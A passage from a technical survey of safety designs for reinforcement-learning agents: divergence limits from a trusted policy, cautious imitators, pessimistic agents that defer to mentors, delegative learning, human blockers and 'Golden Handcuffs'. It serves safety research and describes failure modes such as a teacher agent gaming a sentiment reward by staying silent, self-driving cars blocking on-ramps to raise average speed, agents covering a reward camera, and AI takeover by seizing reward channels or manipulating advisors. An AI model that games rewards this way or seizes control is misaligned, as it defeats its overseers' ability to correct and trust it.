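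Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make matters worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any outcome. Moving one percent of probability to a new plan produces a distance of 0.01, however unlikely the trusted policy is to follow that plan. An agent limited to a distance of 0.01 therefore moves the full one percent to the plan with the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise expected reward, even if the base policy is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL limit at least rules out anything the trusted policy would never do.

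The theorem about new events applies to an ideal imitator, and trained networks can fail in the opposite way. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learned to control simulated robots from demonstrations. The networks became more confident in situations far from the demonstrations, when they should have become less confident. For the bell-shaped distributions they used, the penalty for a given departure from the imitator grows with the inverse square of the imitator's uncertainty. The penalty for a departure of 0.1 is 0.5 nats if the uncertainty is 0.1, and 50 nats if it is 0.01. The agent therefore had to follow the imitator's bad guesses. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with imitators that become less certain away from their data, and the agents learned faster. Unfortunately, Cohen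 and colleagues' agent exploits that same uncertainty.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training. The agent played a teacher in written conversations of 256 tokens. Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base policy. Each time the student replied, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward.

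The usual per-token penalty was hard to tune. A weak penalty had little effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

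The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which earned a neutral 0.5. The 20-nat agent used much of its allowance early on to establish this pattern, and staying silent afterward used very little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agent had too few nats to do that, and it kept the student silent with only moderate success.

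A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So although the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral, it was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text.

They then doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence became more common for the 20-nat agents and stayed about as common for the 10-nat agents. They conclude that developers should look at total divergence rather than divergence per token.

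GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first policy in each pair won, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3 ± 4.1 | 29.0 ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 ± 4.3 | 14.3 ± 4.0 |

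The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with only a small penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It didn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are maximal, since silence is simple whether or not it earns a reward. The experiment used a single base model, so it doesn't show whether more training data would help. No agent waited for a new event before changing its behaviour. In the 2025 abstract, Cohen and colleagues describe the systems of the time as too weak to show the full failure.

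### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed for another purpose. It starts from the same kind of Bayesian beliefs about the person. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the person from most to least probable.
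2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose two models of an office worker have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and α is 0.1. Both models are kept, since 0.4 is more than a tenth of the combined weight.

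| Action | Model A (weight 0.6) | Model B (weight 0.4) | Bayesian average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the report | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Wait for approval | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Delete the security log | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ask the worker | | | | 0.2 |

If model A is right, the worker never deletes the log. The Bayesian average still gives deletion a probability of 0.04, so an agent kept close to it could delete the log every time with a KL divergence of log₂(1/0.04), or 4.6 bits. For an agent kept close to the cautious imitator, the divergence would be infinite, because the imitator gives deletion zero probability.

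If the true model of the person is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger ratio, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Limiting how far the agent diverges from the imitator therefore also limits how far it diverges from the person. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

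The probability that the imitator never drops the true model is at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's prior weight. For 99 percent confidence, α has to be at most a hundredth of w. Designers don't know w, and it may be extremely small. If they had set α to 0.5 in the example, the imitator would have dropped model B, and there would be no guarantee if model B were the true model.

A smaller α keeps more models in, so the imitator asks for help more often. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. Then

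expected value of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …) ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, requests for help become rarer over time, but they may never stop. The limit is also far too high to be useful for planning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of her and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If every model starts with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations. No client ever quit over bad recommendations. The imitator may be much more practical than its theorem suggests, although in the simulation the true model was certain to be among those considered.

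An agent kept close to this imitator must also be able to decline to act. In the office example, the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, so even an agent that chose among the actions in the same proportions would diverge by log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, at every such choice. Over a hundred choices, the divergence would add up to 32 bits. The agent can avoid this divergence if it can hand over to the worker instead, but someone has to be available.

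Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator for a large network. One option is to train several imitators and take the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible account of what the person would do. Several networks trained on the same text could easily make the same mistake. The guarantee also requires that the demonstrators never attempt the thing designers want to prevent. (The same kind of pessimism can apply to an agent's predictions about the world, a design with its own theorems.)

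### Other measures of closeness

Even with a perfect model of the trusted policy, how we measure the agent's closeness to it matters a lot for rare disasters. Suppose a takeover has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ under the trusted policy. The table shows how likely a takeover could become under four limits, each just loose enough to allow any quantilizer with q = 0.01.

| Limit on the agent | Highest possible probability of takeover |
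|---|---|
| No outcome more than 100 times likelier | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| χ² divergence of at most 99 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| KL divergence of at most 6.6 bits | 0.12 |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.99 | 0.99 |

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence of P from Q is the sum of P(x)²/Q(x) over all outcomes, minus one. Because of the square, it rises much faster than KL divergence when an agent makes a rare outcome common. This also matters for the theorem about Bayesian imitators. If the imitator gives the takeover plan a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, a quantilizer based on the imitator remains very unlikely to follow the plan, while a KL limit allows an agent to follow it about one time in eight. But the theorem gives only a minimum for that probability, which could be much higher.

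*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends χ² divergence for a different reason. The paper calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy normally encounters. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while other drivers waited indefinitely.

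Their theorem guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. When r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation if the proxy reward rises by one. If the proxy reward instead rises by less than 0.6 standard deviations, the theorem does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

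The χ² in this formula compares how much time the two policies spend in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Comparing only their choices at each step can miss the cumulative effect of small differences. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looked similar by the step-by-step comparison, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

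Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
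| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The χ² method did best in every row. (For a chatbot that gives single answers, comparing states and actions is the same as comparing actions.) But these figures are for the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which the researchers could find only because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would have to guess both the strength and the correlation r. The method also relies on a second network to estimate how much more likely the agent is than the base policy to reach each state, and this network has almost no data on states that the base policy almost never reaches.

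Kwa and colleagues found another weakness of KL divergence, which arises when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, even if the base policy is exactly the trusted one. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that raises this to one in 10,000 increases its average reward by about 100 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.005 bits. If the huge rewards are errors, the agent has gained nothing of real value, and 99.99 percent of its behaviour is unchanged. With more extreme rewards, the average can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The same change has a χ² divergence of about 10¹⁰, so a χ² limit would prevent it.

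Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to better and better results if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no maximum. They checked two openly available reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. They also searched for text strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in one percent of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. But the errors of real reward models are probably related to quality, so neither theorem fully explains why the KL penalty has worked in practice.

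A maximum reward prevents this failure but doesn't help with the Bayesian imitator, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues already assumes a maximum reward. A maximum can also distort the task. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

All these limits also restrict useful behaviour. In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. A limit on likelihood ratios restricts a brilliant plan as much as a takeover if people are equally unlikely to attempt either. If a scientist has a one in a trillion chance of proposing the right cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten billion chance. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and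 expect their design to reach only "decently superhuman" performance.

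## Planning for the worst case and asking a mentor

An alternative to limiting divergence is to let the agent choose any plan, but have it judge each plan by the worst outcome it can't yet rule out. The agent usually can't rule out a terrible outcome for a plan it hasn't tried, so it avoids such plans without anyone having to list the dangers. But this also means it hardly ever tries anything new, so it needs a mentor to try new things for it.

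Cohen and Hutter worked out this design in their 2020 paper on unprecedented events, and they call the agent pessimistic. Its pessimism is about how the world works, rather than about what a person would do, as with the cautious imitator in the previous section.

### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent has a list of world-models and a list of possible policies for the mentor, and it updates the weights of both as it learns. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. At each step, the agent does the following:

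1. It ranks its world-models from most to least probable and keeps them, starting from the top, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number below 1 that the designer chooses.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value of the mentor's policy if both are right.
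5. If that value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, it lets the mentor take this step. It also does so if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero.

Suppose an agent that buys parts for a factory has three world-models and two plans.

| Plan | Model A (weight 0.70) | Model B (weight 0.26) | Model C (weight 0.04) | Average | Worst case at β = 0.9 | Worst case at β = 0.97 |
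|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual supplier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| New supplier | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.812 | 0.7 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent and the pessimistic agent at β = 0.9 both pick the new supplier. The pessimistic agent ignores model C at this setting because models A and B already cover 96 percent of its belief. At β = 0.97 it has to include model C, in which the new supplier ruins the factory, so it stays with the usual one.

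The new supplier may still get a trial. Suppose the agent draws model A and a model of the mentor in which the mentor switches suppliers. The mentor's predicted value is then 0.9, which is 0.4 above the agent's pessimistic value. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20% chance of asking the mentor. If the mentor does switch and the factory survives, model C loses its weight, and the agent can use the new supplier from then on.

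The agent has to ignore some models, because for any action, a rich enough list includes a model in which that action leads to disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite Chris Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which a learner that planned for the worst conceivable case did more harm than good.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, and that the agent's probability of asking for help falls to zero. They assume that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent therefore never receives a reward of zero, though it can always imagine one.

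In the proof, models that keep predicting badly lose their weight, so every model the agent keeps eventually predicts the results of the agent's own policy accurately. If the mentor's policy were still better, the agent would keep asking for help with some positive probability. It would then see the results of the mentor's actions, its pessimistic estimate of the mentor's policy would become accurate, and it would choose a policy at least as good.

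Neither result includes a rate, so designers don't know how long the agent needs. Both also compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation. An agent that has wrecked the factory still counts as matching its mentor if the mentor could do no better from that point. The performance results therefore give no protection against irreversible mistakes, and that protection has to come from the safety theorem.

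### The safety theorem

Let E be any event that a fast enough program can recognise. The theorem states that

P(the agent never causes E before it has happened) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is the ratio of a modified copy's prior weight to w. The copy is identical to the true world-model except that the reward is zero forever once E happens.

Suppose w is 0.5, c is 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), and the designer wants the guarantee to hold with 99 percent probability. The proof then goes as follows.

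1. The copy and the true model make identical predictions until E happens. Experience therefore changes both weights by the same factor, and the copy's weight stays at 2⁻²⁰ times that of the true model. Nothing the agent observes can refute the copy before E happens.
2. The true model can lose weight through misleading observations, but it rarely loses much. By a standard result about fair bets, Doob's martingale inequality, the probability that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one percent. With 99 percent probability, its weight therefore stays above 0.005 for life.
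3. In that case the copy's weight stays above 0.005 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, for as long as E has not happened.
4. The designer sets 1 − β to this number, about five in a billion. The models the agent ignores have a combined weight below 1 − β, so the copy is never among them.
5. In the copy, any action that triggers E leads to zero reward for ever, so a plan that begins with this action has a pessimistic value of zero. Either some other plan has a higher pessimistic value and the agent follows it, or every plan is at zero and the mentor takes the step.

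The copy is on the agent's list even if nobody has thought of E, because the list contains every world-model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, and adding a test for E doesn't break those limits. The argument also proves slightly more than the theorem. If the true model keeps its weight in step 2, the argument works for every event with c of at least 2⁻²⁰, so the designer can be 99 percent confident about all of these events together, without dividing the one percent risk among them.

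### What the two constants cost

Under a prior that favors shorter programs, each extra bit needed to describe E halves c. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires a 1 − β of about 4 × 10⁻³³. For the earlier definition of takeover, which includes a human judge, 1 − β would have to be vastly smaller, and the agent would have to take almost every conceivable disaster seriously.

The other constant, w, may start out worse than c, because a model of the real world might need a program thousands of bits long. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could take all the actions for a while before the agent starts. The weights at the end of that period then serve as the new prior, and most of the wrong models will have lost weight relative to the true one. This doesn't help with c, since the true model and its copy gain weight together. Everything the mentor does in this period also sets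 a precedent.

The theorem also covers harmless events, such as the clock reaching step 1,000. The agent can't avoid this event by choosing a different action, so the mentor must take step 1,000 for the theorem to hold. The same is true of every step whose number is short enough to describe. In the numerical example there can be at most about a million such steps, because each one needs its own copy of the true model and the weights of all models add up to one. The mentor's work therefore ends eventually, but each extra bit of protection can double it.

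High values of β also limit how far the agent can surpass its mentor. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent at β = 0.99 would do better than many human mentors, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. That seems plausible, but the agent in the example has a β of 0.999999995. It can rely only on patterns it is almost completely sure of, and people may not overlook many such patterns. Cohen and Hutter leave the comparison to experiments, but nobody can run those on the full design because weighing every plan against so many models is intractable. Ebtekar and Cohen later replaced this worst-case search with a simpler rule.

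### The box and the camera again

Pessimism may also remove the incentive to test where the reward comes from. With the earlier numbers, honest work is worth 80 in total, whether the reward is the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. Testing this by covering the camera for one step, and then doing whatever proves best, is worth 100 if the camera model is right and 79.2 if the box model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models judges each plan by its worst case, so it chooses honest work, at 80, over the test, at 79.2.

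Cohen and Hutter offer this as a reason for interest in pessimism, not as a proof, and they recommend being stricter with reassuring arguments than with worrying ones. The safety theorem offers separate protection, since covering the camera is an unprecedented event. But a single accident could remove both protections. If a sheet of paper blew in front of the camera and the reward changed, that would refute the box model and set a precedent for a covered camera.

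### Why the agent doesn't become its mentor

In the coin-flip example described earlier, the mentor's coin is fair, but at any β the agent comes to favour heads, which earns 1, over tails, which earns ½. This shows that the agent doesn't behave more and more like its mentor as β approaches 1, a possibility Cohen and Hutter had wondered about.

This follows from the performance result. The mentor's policy has a value of 0.75, so the agent's value must eventually be at least about 0.75 at every step, including steps where it is about to pick tails. Unlike the mentor, the agent follows a plan with no randomness in it. If it picked tails and then alternated, the value from that step on would be

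½ + ½ · γ / (1 + γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.737, which is too low because the smaller reward comes first and counts for more. The agent therefore has to make up for each tails with a majority of heads soon afterwards, so over time the share of heads exceeds one half by a fixed margin.

This improves performance, because the mentor in this example was passing up reward. The safety concern is that designers can't predict the agent's behavior from the mentor's record, since the agent may usually do something that the mentor does only occasionally.

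### Kosoy's advisor

Other designs also have the agent ask for help, but they require different things of the helper. Theorists usually judge such designs by their regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than a benchmark, such as the best possible policy or the mentor.

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the world and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it looks for another action that passes the check or delegates the step to the advisor.

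The check works because Kosoy requires two things of the advisor. It must never enter a trap, so any action it might take is safe. It must also take a best action with a probability above some minimum ε in every state. This can be a very low standard, since an advisor who acts completely at random meets it in a world without traps.

The agent nevertheless approaches the best possible policy, which may be much better than the advisor's. Its average regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the upper bound on average regret is a tenth as large and the agent makes about ten times as many delegations in total.

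The result is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's because it gives a rate and sets a higher standard, but it depends on the list of hypotheses being short. For N hypotheses, the upper limit on regret also grows with N^(3/2), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so only 100 hypotheses contribute a factor of 1,000. Even if all the other constants were 1, the limit would then fall below 0.1 only for horizons longer than about 10¹⁶ steps.

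An earlier essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), deals more directly with takeover by allowing for "corrupt" states, in which neither the reward nor the advisor is reliable. An agent that had seized its reward channel or manipulated its advisor would be in such a state. The same limit on regret holds if the advisor's actions never lead from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one, and if avoiding corrupt states sacrifices almost no long-term value. Kosoy calls the requirement on the advisor unrealistic for people in the real world. It also rules out the use she cares about most, getting AI to help prevent catastrophes, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid all of them.

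### A human who blocks bad actions

In these designs, the agent decides when to ask. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person instead watched every step and replaced any action that would cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. After four and a half hours, the person was replaced by the Blocker, a neural network trained on the person's decisions.

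They tested this on three Atari games, treating certain outcomes as catastrophes. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, and none in Space Invaders, where it was shooting their own defences. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Some catastrophes remained because the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

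Agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes, but no blocking after the human phase, never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent gradually forgot how bad the catastrophe was and had to cause it again to relearn. The Blocker still worked when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

The method has no regret bound, and it demands the most from the human, who has to recognise every catastrophic action in time and know what to do instead. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can still avert at the last moment, and they estimated that some other Atari games would need years of human labour. A takeover could be under way long before any single step looked catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to avoid carrying out a dangerous sequence of actions, and can do so without recognising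 that it is dangerous.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Bayesian agents need a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and updating a long list is usually intractable. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues at Berkeley have developed a method that relies on similarity instead. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over T steps, which is its chance of surviving all of them. It never sees the probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

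They first prove that asking for help isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are points on a line, divided into 10,000 sections, and each section has its own safe action. The wrong action is fatal only 1 time in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks for help in 1,000 of these sections has to guess in the rest, so over a million steps it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of survival is then about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived. In general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks toward zero, the gap between its chance of survival and the mentor's can approach 1.

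Two further assumptions make it possible to avoid this result. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The second is that if the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

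The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk each one adds. In a later version of the method, where situations lie on a line and the agent takes 100 million steps, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding about a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe (leaving out constants and logarithms). The total added risk is about one percent, and the agent asks for help on about one percent of steps. Both percentages shrink as the number of steps grows.

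*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) provides that version, extending the guarantee from survival to total reward. In its argument, the agent never observes the risks, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. It must therefore be good at avoiding all possible catastrophes at once, which keeps it in much the same states as the mentor. The comparison is also stricter than Cohen and Hutter's, because the agent and mentor start from the same point, so an agent that ruins its prospects counts as a failure.

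The method scales poorly with n, the number of features needed to describe a situation. After T steps, the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). It reaches one percent after 10⁸ steps with one feature, as in the example, but takes 10⁴⁴ steps with ten. The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem.

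The agent also learns nothing from rewards, which appear in the theorem but not in the algorithm. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has no motive to seize its reward channel. But it only imitates its mentor and decides when to ask for help, and the guarantee gives no reason to expect it to do better than the mentor.

| Design | What the adviser must do | Standard of comparison | Limit on regret | Requests for help |
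|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Never cause the event | The mentor, from the agent's current position | No rate; zero in the limit | Probability falls to zero, with no rate |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take a best action | The best policy | (1 − γ)^(1/4) per step | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) in total |
| Saunders and colleagues | Recognise and replace every catastrophic action | None | None | Constant supervision until the Blocker takes over |
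| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Avoid catastrophe, with a learnable policy that carries over to similar situations | The mentor's chance of survival | T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T in total | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T in total |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, and earn the reward that the agent should match | The mentor's total reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · log T in total | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in total |

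(The limits leave out constants, which can be large.)

All these designs need someone to be available when the agent asks. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, for a reward of zero. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit to how negative the reward can be. Plaut proves that if every situation is far from anything the agent has experienced, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting gives a positive reward, and its average regret can't shrink to zero. So even an agent that can safely decline needs someone to provide the first examples of when to act.

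## Making the agent afraid to lose a good position

The pessimistic agent compares plans by their worst outcomes. In April 2026, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen showed that an ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages over outcomes, becomes similarly cautious if designers widen the range of rewards it thinks possible. They call the design Golden Handcuffs, a term for pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving.

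Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers worlds where the reward can be as low as −L, a large negative number that the designers choose. It never receives a negative reward, and is cautious only because it can't yet rule out those worlds.

Suppose its usual work reliably earns 0.8 per step, and a new scheme would earn 1 per step unless it leads to a reward of −L for ever. If p is the agent's probability of that permanent loss, and values are scaled to the same range as single rewards, then

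value of the scheme = (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the agent would try the scheme whenever p was below 0.2. With an L of one million, it tries the scheme only if p is below about one in five million. Covering the camera or seizing control of the reward would also gain the agent at most 0.2 per step here, so a very small suspicion of permanent loss deters it from doing either.

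The agent's caution depends on having a good position to lose. A new agent has reason to fear almost everything. A long run of good rewards makes its usual behaviour look safe, but gives it much less reason to think that schemes it has never tried are safe.

### When a mentor takes over

Like AIXI, the agent uses the short-program prior over all computable worlds, but with the wider range of rewards. Most of the time it follows an optimising policy, which takes the action with the highest expected value. It calculates this value as if it would always stay in control. In two situations, a mentor acts in the agent's place.

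The first is a safety handover, which happens whenever the agent expects a value of −1 or lower from even the best policy. Real rewards are never negative, so this prediction is always wrong, and it shows that the agent's expectations depend heavily on dangers it can't rule out. By the formula above, assigning a probability of 2/(L + 1) to permanent loss is enough to force a handover. When L is a million, that probability is about two in a million.

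The other is a random period of mentor control. The optimising policy might never discover that a mentor's way of working earns more, so the agent occasionally lets a randomly chosen mentor act for a while and learns from the results. In Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, a period starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. As t grows, the periods get slightly longer but much rarer. At γ = 0.99, the schedule is as follows.

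| Step | Chance of starting a period | Length of the period | Share of steps in mentor periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1 in 100 | 230 steps | about 70% |
| One billion | 1 in 1,000 | 345 steps | about 26% |
| One trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 461 steps | about 4% |

The mentors therefore still choose most of the actions after a million steps. Relying on mentors this much is more practical when they are trusted AI policies than when they are people.

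### How quickly it matches the best mentor

Let the shortfall at a step be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's, or zero if the agent's value is higher. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

expected value of (shortfall₁² + shortfall₂² + … + shortfall_T²) ≤ constant · T^(2/3) · ln T

The limit on the average squared shortfall therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/3). If the agent runs a thousand times longer, the limit falls to about a tenth, ignoring the logarithm. The agent can't make up for doing worse than a mentor at some steps by doing better at others, because a shortfall is never negative.

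The theorem assumes that the true world is among the computable worlds the agent considers and that real rewards never fall below zero. Like the 2020 results, it compares the agent with its mentors from the agent's current position, so it gives no protection against an irreversible mistake. The constant also grows if the random periods rarely select the best mentor.

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. They noted that traps make it impossible to bound regret against the best possible policy. The new theorem gives a rate by using a more modest standard, which is how well the mentors would perform from the agent's current position.

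The rate is good, but the constant is enormous. With a single mentor, L = 1,000,000, γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the true world, the theorem's limit on the average squared shortfall takes about 2 × 10⁴³ steps to fall below 1. Until then the theorem is uninformative, because a squared shortfall can never exceed 1. Doubling L multiplies the number of steps by 64.

Safety handovers have a separate limit:

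expected number of safety handovers ≤ L · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world. For the predicted value to reach −1, the agent must expect negative rewards with an average probability of at least 1/L, with later steps counting for less. These expectations are mistaken, and the world-models that produce them lose weight when the negative rewards do not arrive. Because the true world starts with weight w, the agent can make only a limited total of such mistakes, measured by ln(1/w). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a mistaken expectation about the distant future can last for many steps before experience refutes it.

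With the same numbers, the limit is about 7 billion steps, or 220 years of mentor control if each step lasts one second. This is an upper bound, so the actual number of handovers could be far smaller.

### Measuring how new a moment is

The safety theorem needs a measure of how new the present moment is. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. Telling her to take the 1,000th exit requires about ten bits for the number. "The first exit after the first bridge" is a short instruction even if the bridge is very far away. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because she would have to turn off before knowing where the bridge is.

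The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end, without reading any further. A long, complicated history can have low stopping complexity. Years of camera footage may take an enormous number of bits to describe, but "stop the first time something covers the camera" is a short program.

*Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced stopping complexity for a different purpose. The paper treats a law of nature as a list of observations that must never occur. A program can check incoming data against this list and halt as soon as an observation breaks the law. A moment can therefore have low stopping complexity because a simple law, such as "nothing ever covers the camera", has just failed for the first time.

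A program can also pick out any moment by counting to its step number. For step one million, this takes between 20 and 30 bits, plus a fixed overhead. A moment stands out only if a program shorter than that can pick it out.

Ebtekar and Cohen mostly use a related quantity, the stopping probability M. This is the probability that a program written by flipping a coin for each bit halts exactly at the present moment. If the stopping complexity is k bits, M is at least 2^(−k). A program can halt only once while reading a given history, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in that history add up to at most one. At most 1,000 of those moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or higher.

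### The safety theorem

The theorem states that a mentor acts whenever M is at least C′/(L + 1), where C′ is a fixed number, and that the optimising policy never takes an action that would raise M to that level.

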